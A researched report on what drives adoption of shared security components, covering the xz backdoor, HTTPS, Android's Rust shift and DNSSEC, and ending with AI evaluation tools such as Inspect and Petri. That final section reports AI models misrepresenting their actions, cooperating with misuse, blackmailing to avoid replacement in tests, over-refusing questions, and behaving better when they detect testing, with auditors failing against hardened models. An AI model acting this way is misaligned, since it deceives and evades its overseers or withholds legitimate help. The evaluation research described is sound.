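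An engineer who distrusted everything from the NSA would have been right about the random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about the curves. The agency's record was a good reason to examine both more closely, but it gave no basis for choosing between them, and the designs were a better guide. In 2007 cryptographers could work out exactly how a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would operate, while a backdoor in the curves would have depended on a weakness that nobody had found. The NSA could have avoided the dispute over the curves by documenting how it had made the seeds.

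### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in almost every version of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should share the work. He eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that would let whoever held a particular key run commands on affected servers.

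On 29 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the XZ backdoor to a public security mailing list. He had noticed that logins to a test machine were using more processor time than they should, about half a second each, and traced the delay to XZ. By then the bad versions had reached the testing editions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable ones.

XZ had nothing wrong with it for most of its life, so earlier reviews would have found no problem. The danger came from a change in who controlled it, which is what engineers who worry about losing control have in mind. But the case is a weak argument for writing one's own compression code, because most of the people who avoided the danger were still using an older version of the same free component.

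The XZ attack does support having fewer dependencies. The attackers' target was OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, which doesn't use XZ. Several Linux distributors had modified OpenSSH to tell systemd, the program that starts other services, when it was ready. To do this they linked in systemd's whole library, which loaded XZ. The message is very simple, and in July 2024 OpenSSH's developers added their own small implementation that doesn't need the library. It would be hard to call that bias, even though they rewrote something that was available free.

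### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off because earlier rockets had needed it for a quick restart if controllers stopped the countdown at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for it in flight. While running, it converted a figure related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against values that were too large, but not this one, because on Ariane 4 the figure could never get that big.

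Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a number conversion in the guidance software failed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The code had a good record and came from the same rocket family, so nobody had reason to distrust it as outside work, and nobody did. The case supports Leveson's argument that a component is only as safe as its fit with the system around it. According to the board, the unit's requirements left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody had tested the unit against it. A realistic simulation would have exposed the fault, so the engineers could have reused the code safely if they had done the assurance work.

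### Why these cases and not others

Every case here is famous or left a public archive. Inquiry boards investigate rockets that explode, not those that fly successfully on reused software. Also missing are companies that wrote their own encryption and were never attacked, and companies whose home-made encryption failed without anyone finding out. Counting the cases on each side would therefore be meaningless. It would be wrong to conclude from three disasters involving reused components that reuse is dangerous, or from Telegram's troubles that every home-made protocol is weak.

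The people involved are unusual too. Donenfeld, Biggers and Biesheuvel could all judge cryptographic code line by line, and Hellwig knew more about the kernel's DMA code than almost anyone, so they understood whatever they refused. The hospital's programmers would depend much more on reputation and on whatever their managers had heard. Mailing lists record what people said at the time, which is better than asking them years later, but people who write to a public list are also trying to win the argument.

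Case histories are more useful for disproving general claims, since one good counterexample is enough. OpenSSH shows that a competent team can sensibly rewrite a free component, and Hellwig's reply to Krummrich shows that an offer to do all the maintenance doesn't always end an objection. The order of events also helps. Donenfeld dealt with many of the technical complaints in 2018, but the dispute continued into 2019. Measuring how often each kind of refusal occurs would require choosing cases before knowing how they ended, for instance by following every outside library that developers proposed to a few large projects in a single year.

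## Which levers raised adoption

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Chrome browser loaded between 30% and 45% of web pages over an encrypted connection in 2015, and 95% to 99% by about 2020. Before that rise, many site owners had done without this protection for two decades.

Several organisations were using different levers in those years, so the rise in adoption doesn't show by itself which levers worked. To judge a lever, we need to know how many people used the component beforehand, how much that number changed, how long the change took and what else changed in the meantime.

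### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. To use it, a site needs a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm a site's identity. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019) describes how expensive and laborious it was to get one in 2015. The five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. An administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the site and configure the server by hand, which could take over an hour even if the authority issued the certificate at once. This work had to be repeated every year or so, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them.

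Aas and several co-authors helped create Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the server can request, install and renew them automatically.

Sites also had other reasons to switch to HTTPS. Google had started to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results, and the US government had required HTTPS on its own sites. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people about entering passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages, and in July 2018 Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure".

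The size of the change depends on what researchers count. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) combined browser records with scans of servers, because a few huge sites account for much of what people load. The table lists its results with those of Thompson and Aas and their colleagues.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded over HTTPS in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) |
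| 100 leading non-Google sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) |
| About a million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) |
| The same list, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) |
| 141,000 consistently popular sites, no HTTPS | 44% (2015) | 14% (January 2019) |

Felt and colleagues give 17% instead of 10% in their discussion, but 10% is the figure in their results.

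Making certificates free was probably not enough to raise adoption. StartCom, another certificate authority, had offered free certificates since 2011, but four years later most page loads were still unencrypted. The comparison is imperfect because StartCom's offer excluded commercial use, and it charged sites to cancel a certificate, which many had to do after Heartbleed.

Comparing two web servers gives a better idea of what automation adds, because the certificates are free on both. Caddy obtains and renews Let's Encrypt certificates automatically, and nearly all sites running on it use HTTPS. Apache, which is far more popular, has an optional module that does much the same, but Aas and colleagues found that few sites had adopted it. People who choose Caddy may care more about security, but the difference fits the experiments in which developers overlooked protections they had to switch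 on.

Automation also shifted the decision from site owners to their hosts. Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and the website builder Wix turned on HTTPS for all its users. About half of all domain names with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies provide. Many site owners therefore never considered HTTPS, so their opinion of it had no effect. Aas and colleagues argue that the hosts could hardly have done this if they had needed to pay for each certificate, and that Let's Encrypt could not have afforded to give away millions of certificates if its staff had to check each one. If they are right, price and automation depended on each other, and there is no clear way to separate their contributions.

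The effect of the browser warnings is easier to separate, at least roughly. Aas and colleagues tracked the 141,000 popular sites through five snapshots:

| Snapshot | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | – |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 |

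The number of sites without HTTPS fell by 14% from January 2016 to February 2017, when free automatic certificates were available but the warnings had barely started. It fell by 38% over the next 11 months and by 32% in the year after that. We would expect this if the warnings persuaded popular sites to switch. But hosting companies were also still adding Let's Encrypt during 2017, so we can't attribute all of the faster decline to the warnings.

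The first row is a reason not to credit Let's Encrypt with too much. Almost 6,000 of these sites adopted HTTPS in the months before Let's Encrypt had any real presence, a faster rate than in the year that followed. Some may have been customers of Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites and had provided free automatic HTTPS since 2014. Of the long-standing popular sites that used Let's Encrypt by 2019, 75% had already had HTTPS with a certificate from someone else, so for them Let's Encrypt was a cheaper supplier. It probably contributed more among small sites, most of which were new to HTTPS.

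Both levers worked better in some countries than in others. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States and 36% in Japan, although the same certificates and browsers were available in both countries. Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap.

HTTPS adoption has lagged where automation isn't possible, even with the same browser and the same labels. On Linux, Chrome loads 84% of pages over HTTPS, but nearly 97% if private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, are left out. No authority can issue an ordinary certificate for a private address, because the same address exists on millions of separate networks. Private addresses are also harder to attack, so their owners have less reason to adopt HTTPS.

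The Chrome team contacted the companies behind most of the remaining unencrypted traffic on public sites. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of them, switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". The team planned to make Chrome ask permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting with the version due in October 2026. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one such warning a week. In 2015, the same rule would have interrupted people on most pages they opened, and they would probably have turned the warnings off or changed browser. Such a visible penalty became practical only after cheap certificates had made unencrypted sites rare.

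### Code that won't compile

Google went further and took the unsafe option away from its own programmers. The danger was a variant of the hostile-comment attack that Django's templates prevent. For example, a search page may read the search terms from its web address and display them. An attacker can then send people a link with a small program in place of the search terms. If the page inserts that text as part of its own HTML, the browser runs the program.

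In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), Wang, Bangert and Kern describe how they listed the browser functions that can turn text into running code and altered Google's compilers to reject any program that calls them directly. Programmers instead use replacement functions that accept only special types of value. Only an approved function can turn ordinary text into one of these types, for example by stripping out anything executable or confirming that the text is a fixed part of the program. The compiler then only has to check types, which it does anyway, rather than trace where every piece of text came from.

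Old code would have failed these checks in thousands of places. Google exempted it automatically, so existing programs still compiled, and teams fixed the old code over time or left it until they replaced it. Anyone who wanted an exemption for new code had to ask a security specialist. The specialists also took turns answering questions, and the compiler's error messages often came with a suggested correction.

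Some teams had already used the checks voluntarily when Google made them compulsory for all its JavaScript in early 2018. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of more than a million files had an exemption. The burden on programmers seems to have been small. They submitted about 10,000 code changes involving JavaScript each week, but after an initial campaign the specialists received an average of one question a week on the company's forum. During the first months of wide use, the specialists reviewed fewer than eight exemption requests a week.

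The rule clearly caused this adoption, since code that broke it could not enter the company's repository. It is harder to establish whether the rule reduced attacks. In one product, people found 10 flaws of this kind in the year before the team adopted the new functions, 2 in the year it was converting its code and 1 in the year after, but this was a single, unusually keen team. Across the company, such flaws made up a falling share of the serious problems that outsiders reported, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures may have helped. Their better evidence is that a growing proportion of the remaining flaws came from old, exempted code, even though the amount of that code was shrinking. A rule that protects only new code would produce this pattern, and it isn't obvious that a general improvement in Google's security would.

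Google had unusual advantages. Nearly all its code is in one repository, every change needs a review, and everyone uses the same compilers. Wang and colleagues say that adoption takes more work in a company without these advantages. The hospital team that needs an encryption library could still forbid direct calls to AES in its own program, but it would have to write and maintain a check to enforce the ban and decide who grants exceptions.

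Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) concludes more broadly, from a decade of such work at Google, that the safety of software emerges from the languages, libraries and tools used to build and run it. That may well be right, but the programme provides little evidence about not-invented-here bias, because the safe functions came from Google's own security engineers and not from outsiders.

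Trusted Types, a version for outsiders, puts similar checks into the browser, where any website can switch them on. The security firm PortSwigger reports that engineers found no further flaws of this kind in several Google applications that had done so. But each site has to choose to enable Trusted Types, so, like every optional protection, it can go unused.

### New code first on Android

A company with millions of lines of C++ can't forbid C++ overnight. Around 2019, the developers of Android, Google's phone operating system, started writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages and mostly left the old code alone. Google (2024) explains why this works faster than one might expect.

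People find and fix flaws over time, so old code that nobody changes tends to get safer. If flaws survive for an average of *L* years and disappear at a steady rate, the fraction left after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/*L*).

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the fraction left after five years is *e*^(−2), or about 0.14. Five-year-old code would have about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, which is what Google observed in Android and Chrome. A wider study of open-source software implied 3.4 times fewer. Most of the danger is therefore in recent code, so a team that writes new code in a safe language can reduce its total number of flaws without rewriting old code. In Google's simulation, the total fell even though unsafe code kept growing.

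These are averages, and some flaws, like the SHA-3 bug that Python inherited, last much longer. The calculation also assumes that people keep looking for flaws in the old code. A company that lost interest in that code would not see this improvement.

The actual figures resemble the simulation:

| Android | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws as a share of all flaws | 76% (2019) | 24% (2024), below 20% (2025) |
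| Number of memory-safety flaws | 223 (2019) | About 36 (2024, estimated from the first nine months) |
| Net new Rust code by Google's Android developers | Very little (2020–2022) | Slightly more than C++ (first three quarters of 2025) |

The number of memory-safety flaws is better evidence than their share, which would also fall if other kinds of flaws became more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives the 2019 figure and puts the 2024 total at under 50, which agrees with Google's estimate. Android's engineers also made their C and C++ code safer during those years, and Google says this may explain why the results were even better than the simulation predicted. Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe like Rust, also contributed to the fall.

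These figures could soon be out of date. Android's November 2026 updates fixed over 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), and so many reports arriving at once could change the shares for 2026 considerably.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes. Similar-sized Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions, and developers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But the work wasn't assigned at random, and teams may have chosen Rust for cleaner, more self-contained jobs. Even so, the figures should help advocates persuade managers who have deadlines to meet.

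Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than C and C++ code. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which its developers had found one such flaw, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, against roughly 1,000 for C and C++ in the past. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, even though the estimate rests on a single flaw. If the true average were as high as 5.6 flaws in that much code, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of finding one or none, and Rust would still have about 900 times fewer flaws per line. The greater uncertainty is whether people have searched young Rust code as thoroughly as C++ code that attackers have studied for years.

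Google prepared for this by developing tools to connect Rust to C++, giving the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve that connection, and training its programmers. It has since introduced Rust in more difficult places. In April 2026 it described doing so in the baseband of its Pixel phones, the part that communicates with the mobile network. A smaller firm that copied the rule about new code without this support might find that most of its new code constantly has to call the old code.

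### Paying registrars to sign

The Netherlands and Sweden tried paying to get DNSSEC adopted, which uses signatures to prevent forged answers in the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates a name, such as a hospital's web address, into the numeric address of a server, so an attacker who forges the answer can send patients to a fake site. With DNSSEC, the company that runs a domain's records signs them with a key, and the registry in charge of the ending, such as .nl, publishes a fingerprint of that key. A resolver, the machine that looks up names for a user, can then check the signature and the fingerprint. The signature gives no protection if the fingerprint is missing or the resolver doesn't check.

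The Dutch and Swedish registries gave registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a small yearly discount for each name signed with DNSSEC. A discount of 30 cents matters little to the owner of one domain, but a registrar with half a million names would save €150,000 a year, and it can sign them all with the same software. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), found that about half of .nl and .se names had signing keys, compared with about 1% of .com, .net and .org names. The technology was the same, so the size of the gap is fairly strong evidence that the discounts raised adoption. However, the two registries had also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, and a few large registrars accounted for most of the difference, so the effect of the discounts alone could be smaller than the gap suggests.

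Signing often gave less protection than it appeared to. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (2017), a companion study of .com, .net and .org by much the same group, found that 31% of signed domains lacked records that resolvers need to check signatures. Of the resolvers tested, 82% requested the signatures but only 12% tried to verify them. A Dutch registrar could therefore sign a domain correctly and collect its discount, yet protect only the minority of users whose resolvers checked. *Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment* (2018), by Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, found that the discounts were associated with much more signing, but that many large operators neglected recommended practices for their keys.

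This is nominal adoption again, and the discount helped cause it. A registry gets the behavior it rewards, so it should give the discount only for signatures that pass a check and keys that meet a standard. Even this would not make resolvers verify the signatures, because different companies run them.

DNSSEC also shows why Let's Encrypt spread more easily than some of its rivals. A system named DANE, published three years before Let's Encrypt opened, lets sites prove their identity through DNSSEC instead of certificate authorities. Aas and colleagues report that hardly any web servers use it and no major browser supports it. Sites and browsers were each waiting for the other to adopt it first. Let's Encrypt avoided this by getting IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for its certificates, so nearly every browser accepted them from the first day.

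### Pledges and roadmaps

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) relied on persuasion. In May 2024, 68 software companies signed its Secure by Design pledge, and the number later passed 250. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as getting more customers to use a second login step, reducing default passwords and eliminating whole classes of flaw. The pledge is voluntary, and companies choose how to measure their progress and report it themselves.

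Some signatories did make large changes. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business began to require a second login step for its most powerful accounts, and Microsoft did the same for people who manage its Azure cloud. But Amazon had announced its plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, and Microsoft was already overhauling its security after serious break-ins. A company that already intends to do something has good reason to sign a pledge to do it. Without a comparison with similar firms that didn't sign, these changes are weak evidence that the pledge worked.

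In October 2024 CISA and the FBI also asked manufacturers of products written in memory-unsafe languages to publish a roadmap by 1 January 2026 for dealing with memory-safety flaws, starting with their most exposed code. This request wasn't binding either, and manufacturers didn't have to file their roadmaps centrally, so there is no reliable count of how many complied. Google has published the most detailed results of any large company, but Android's developers had started moving to memory-safe languages about five years before the request.

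A firm can publish a roadmap without writing any Rust, so government guidance could produce the kind of feigned adoption that Lifshitz-Assaf found at NASA. The guidance may still help engineers who already want to change languages and need something to show their managers, but nobody has measured this.

### Seat belts and the Cyber Resilience Act

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent for free, an offer much like a free encryption library. American regulations required lap and shoulder belts in the front of new cars from 1968, but many American cars had two separate, awkward belts until a further rule took effect for 1974 models. Some large companies therefore took more than ten years to use a proven, free design in all their cars.

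In the early 1980s, only about one American in seven wore a seat belt, even though cars were fitted with them. When Britain made wearing front-seat belts compulsory in January 1983, use rose from about 40% to more than 90% almost at once. Such a large and sudden rise, on the date of the law, is hard to explain by anything other than the law. Belt laws had similar effects in many other places.

The United States also tried to remove the unsafe option, as Google later did with its compilers. Most 1974-model cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this, and Congress abolished the requirement within the year. Google's engineers could ask for an exemption and get a suggested correction, and they worked for the company that made the rule. Drivers had no similar way to avoid the requirement, but they could use their votes to put pressure on Congress.

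Seat belt laws are strong evidence that compulsion can change what users do, but weaker evidence about engineering teams. A police officer can see whether someone is wearing a seat belt, but can't see whether a program protects its encryption key.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will be a closer test. Its reporting duties have already begun, but most of its requirements, including secure default settings, are due to apply from 11 December 2027, so there can't yet be before-and-after evidence of their effects. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't tell manufacturers which components to use. A firm could comply by adopting a good library or by building its own and documenting it well, so the law could succeed without increasing the use of shared components.

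### Cheaper code from AI

AI could do some of the rewriting work that has kept old code in unsafe languages. In 2024 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started TRACTOR, a programme to automate translation from C to Rust.

A literal translation from C to Rust leaves the old dangers in place. C2Rust, an older tool that doesn't rely on AI, produces Rust that behaves the same way as the original C, but it marks most of the code "unsafe". A useful translator has to work out which part of the program owns each piece of data, which isn't written in the C code. Someone then has to check that the new program still does the same job.

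AI can also make existing code safer without replacing it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after correcting bugs. Such proofs used to require a great deal of expert labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The new proofs are limited in scope. One set, for instance, proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

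Proofs like these reduce the assurance work for anyone who wants to use the libraries, but not the work of fitting a library into a product, which made Python's adoption of the HACL* code so slow. The project is also too recent for us to know whether more teams now choose those libraries.

The same AI makes it easier to write a component in-house. The earlier worked comparison helps to show which effect is larger. There, a team bears a share *s* of the loss if the component fails. Suppose that AI cuts the work of writing code, or of fitting an outside part, by 80%:

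| What AI changes | Cost of adopting | Cost of building | Team prefers adopting if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 + 20*s* | 60 + 80*s* | *s* > 0.25 |
| Writing and fitting cost 80% less | 43 + 20*s* | 20 + 80*s* | *s* > 0.38 |
| Checking the outside part costs 80% less too | 27 + 20*s* | 20 + 80*s* | *s* > 0.12 |
| The home-made part's chance of failure also falls from 8% to 3% | 27 + 20*s* | 20 + 30*s* | *s* > 0.70 |

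If AI only speeds up coding, building becomes more attractive, because the team still has to spend 20 days checking the outside part. If AI also speeds up checking, adopting becomes more attractive. If it also makes home-made components nearly as safe as shared ones, most teams will build their own, but the choice will hardly matter, because the total burden on everyone is 47 days for adopting and 50 for building.

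Teams can also go without protection, which in that example costs 200*s*. Originally, a team went without if *s* was below about 0.42. With faster coding alone, a team goes without only if *s* is below 0.17, builds its own component if *s* is between 0.17 and 0.38, and adopts the shared one if *s* is higher. No team that used to adopt switches to building. The new builders would otherwise have had no protection, so even an inferior component leaves their users better off. Where a law or a customer already requires some protection, faster coding makes the outcome worse, because teams with *s* between 0.25 and 0.38 build a weaker component instead of adopting the shared one.

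The numbers are invented, so they show only what the answer depends on. The evidence from actual AI tools is mixed. The coding agents described earlier rarely added new libraries, but Gemini seemed to lead some developers to safer password storage. Easier coding probably makes in-house building more common. Whether that does harm depends mostly on whether teams also use AI to check what they build, and programmers' overconfidence in the earlier experiments suggests that many won't.

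### The levers compared

The table ranks the levers by the strength of the evidence that they raised adoption by engineering teams and website owners, so a lever near the bottom may still work well. The table omits warnings in libraries and training in perspective-taking because neither has a before-and-after record from working projects.

Most of the successful levers either cut the work of adoption to almost nothing or gave the decision to someone else. None depended on changing anyone's opinion of outside components. Opinion may still have been the obstacle, since a large enough saving can outweigh a dislike, as the example of the biased team showed.

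| Rank | Lever | Evidence | Conditions it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing the unsafe option (Google's compilers) | Over 99% of files covered within three years; fewer flaws, though with other possible causes; one company | Authority over all the code, good replacements, exemptions for old code |
| 2 | Free and automatic supply (Let's Encrypt) | Very large rise across the web; adoption was already growing, and price and automation can't be separated | Hosting companies that switch it on for everyone; acceptance by existing browsers |
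| 3 | Payment (DNSSEC discounts) | About half of names signed, against 1% elsewhere; much weaker evidence of protection | A few large sellers who can act in bulk; payment tied to signatures that work |
| 4 | New code first (Android) | Rust overtook C++ in new code; memory-safety flaws fell by over 80% in five years; one company, with other safety work under way | Tools that connect old and new code, training, steady support from management |
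| 5 | Visible penalties (browser warnings) | Popular sites switched faster after the warnings began; other levers were active too | A cheap way to comply; few enough offenders that users tolerate the warnings |
| 6 | Compulsion by law | Strong for drivers and seat belts; no results yet from the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Something that inspectors can check; public acceptance |
| 7 | Cheaper switching through AI | Proofs for 123 libraries, but no figures on adoption | Cheaper checking as well as cheaper coding |
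| 8 | Pledges and guidance (CISA) | Some firms made changes, several of them already planned; no comparison group | Public, comparable measures of progress, which CISA did not require |

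## What AI developers have adopted so far

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. System cards are the best public record of which outside components frontier developers use, although each company decides what to include. Application developers rarely publish anything similar, so there is much less evidence about them.

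### Inspect

A team testing a model needs software that sends the model questions, runs any code it writes where that code can't do damage, and grades the results. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released free in May 2024, does all of this. According to its documentation, a test has three parts. The dataset contains questions, with correct answers or grading instructions. The solver puts each question to the model, and may give it tools or ask it to criticise its own answer. The scorer grades the result, often with the help of another model.

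Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had already written its own testing software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists Apollo's initial reservations about switching. Apollo would have less control over the design and might wait longer for new features. A general-purpose tool would be more complicated than one written for Apollo's needs. Moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Engineers raised much the same worries about Rust.

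Apollo then built and ran tests in Inspect for three months and decided to retire its own software. Inspect could handle Apollo's existing work and was likely to gain features that Apollo would have needed months to build. The maintainers often answered difficult questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo couldn't have learned this from the code, so a trial may be a good way to address doubts about a maintainer, although few adopters will get such attentive service.

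This is the clearest case in AI of a shared component replacing in-house work, but Apollo evaluates frontier models and doesn't train them. METR, another evaluator, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* mentions both organisations and counts more than 240 contributors, but it names no frontier developer as a user. In 2024 UK AISI said the contributors included frontier labs, without identifying them. A company can contribute to Inspect without adopting it, since Inspect connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and each of them has a reason to fix bugs in it even if its own researchers use something else.

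### How Petri works

Someone still has to write the tests that Inspect runs. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of that work by using one AI model to test another. It runs on top of Inspect.

A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of something to investigate. A seed for testing whether a model hides its mistakes might describe a hospital where an AI assistant tidies the patient database. An auditor model plays the hospital's manager and asks the target, the model under test, to remove duplicate records. The database doesn't exist, so when the target tries to use it, the auditor makes up a response, such as a message that 40 genuine records were deleted. The auditor, still playing the manager, then asks how the work went. If the conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something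 else. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for deception and other behaviour, so researchers know which transcripts to read first.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores for each target. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on the choice of seeds. A model that lies in half of the situations that tempt it to will lie in 5% of conversations if 20 of 200 seeds contain such a temptation, and in 10% if 40 do.

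Petri also has more serious limits. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) points out that an audit can only be as good as the auditor model. Many targets detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic reduced this detection in its own Claude models by a median of 47% by making the scenarios more realistic, but some targets then missed the temptation in the scenario. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which auditing systems in current use largely failed against models that researchers had hardened against them. Petri has had far less scrutiny than cryptographers have given AES, so a developer could reasonably decline to rely on it alone.

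### Who uses Petri

Anthropic, which made Petri, has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also uses separate internal auditing tools. UK AISI used an early version of Petri to test Sonnet 4.5 and later made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an alignment audit with "an internal tool built off of Petri 2.0". Petri comes from Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had published Petri results in which Grok 4 often acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done, more than any other model in the comparison. Hussinger and Wastyn found that German manufacturers resisted knowledge from competitors, but xAI adopted a competitor's tool soon after Grok 4 had done badly on it.

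xAI adapted Petri by writing its own seeds and making the scenarios more realistic. A company worried about losing control would want a copy it could alter, but so would a company that simply needed to fit the tool to its own systems. The audit also seems to have been more than nominal adoption, since xAI published a bad result. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of the relevant tests, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI released the model anyway, and its system card doesn't show whether the audit changed any decision.

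Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder created Inspect. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the transfer in May, a month after xAI's system card. Anthropic said independence from any AI lab would help people see the results as neutral. Anthropic's ownership evidently hadn't stopped xAI from using Petri, but other competitors may care more about who owns it.

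Outsiders can also run Petri on a model whether or not its developer wants them to. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) mentions an independent Petri evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators adopted Petri in that case, but this is not evidence that Moonshot did.

### Tests borrowed from outside

Frontier developers borrow individual tests more readily than whole tools. The table gives incomplete lists of examples from the companies' own reports and from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which summarises such reports. The Institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

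| Developer | Outside tests it used | In-house tests beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Virology tasks developed with the nonprofit SecureBio; part of SWE-bench Verified | Two sets of AI research tasks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified; additional testing by METR | Interview questions for its research engineers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR | A test of acting without detection |
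| DeepSeek, 2025 | Several public sets of safety questions | Its own safety questions |
| Meta, April 2026 | MASK, AgentHarm, AgentDojo, StrongREJECT, Google DeepMind's stealth test, Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment | A test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| xAI, April 2026 | MASK, AgentHarm, AgentDojo, Anthropic's sycophancy test, OpenAI's MakeMeSay | Several thousand harmful requests |

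Rivalry has not prevented this kind of sharing. Academics created SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. OpenAI removed its faulty questions to make SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic then used the hardest part of that version. Meta published a comparison that favoured its competitors on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model will do things like blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Meta's Muse Spark scored 47.7, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0, the best possible result.

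In each of these cases, the outside tests supplemented in-house ones. Developers also change the tests they borrow. xAI used a modified version of MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and Meta altered StrongREJECT, which measures whether tricks can get a model to answer harmful requests. Such changes may improve a test, but they make it risky to compare two companies' scores on tests with the same name.

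Frontier developers have a good reason to keep some tests private. Publishing a test can weaken it, because later models may learn about it from the web. A good encryption library doesn't have this problem, since its security depends on keeping the key secret. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the model's output often included remarks about being in a test when the test was public, but almost never on Meta's internal tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta examined 20 evaluations more closely and found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in three, mainly externally developed tests with public materials. A developer that writes its own private tests may therefore be acting sensibly even when excellent public ones are free.

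### Sharing results and admitting assessors

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's models, and they published the findings that August. Anthropic adapted its automated auditors for the exercise and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

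Both companies got an outside check without having to install, learn or reveal anyone's software. Neither adopted the other's components, so the exchange gives little evidence about whether either company would use the other's tools on its own models.

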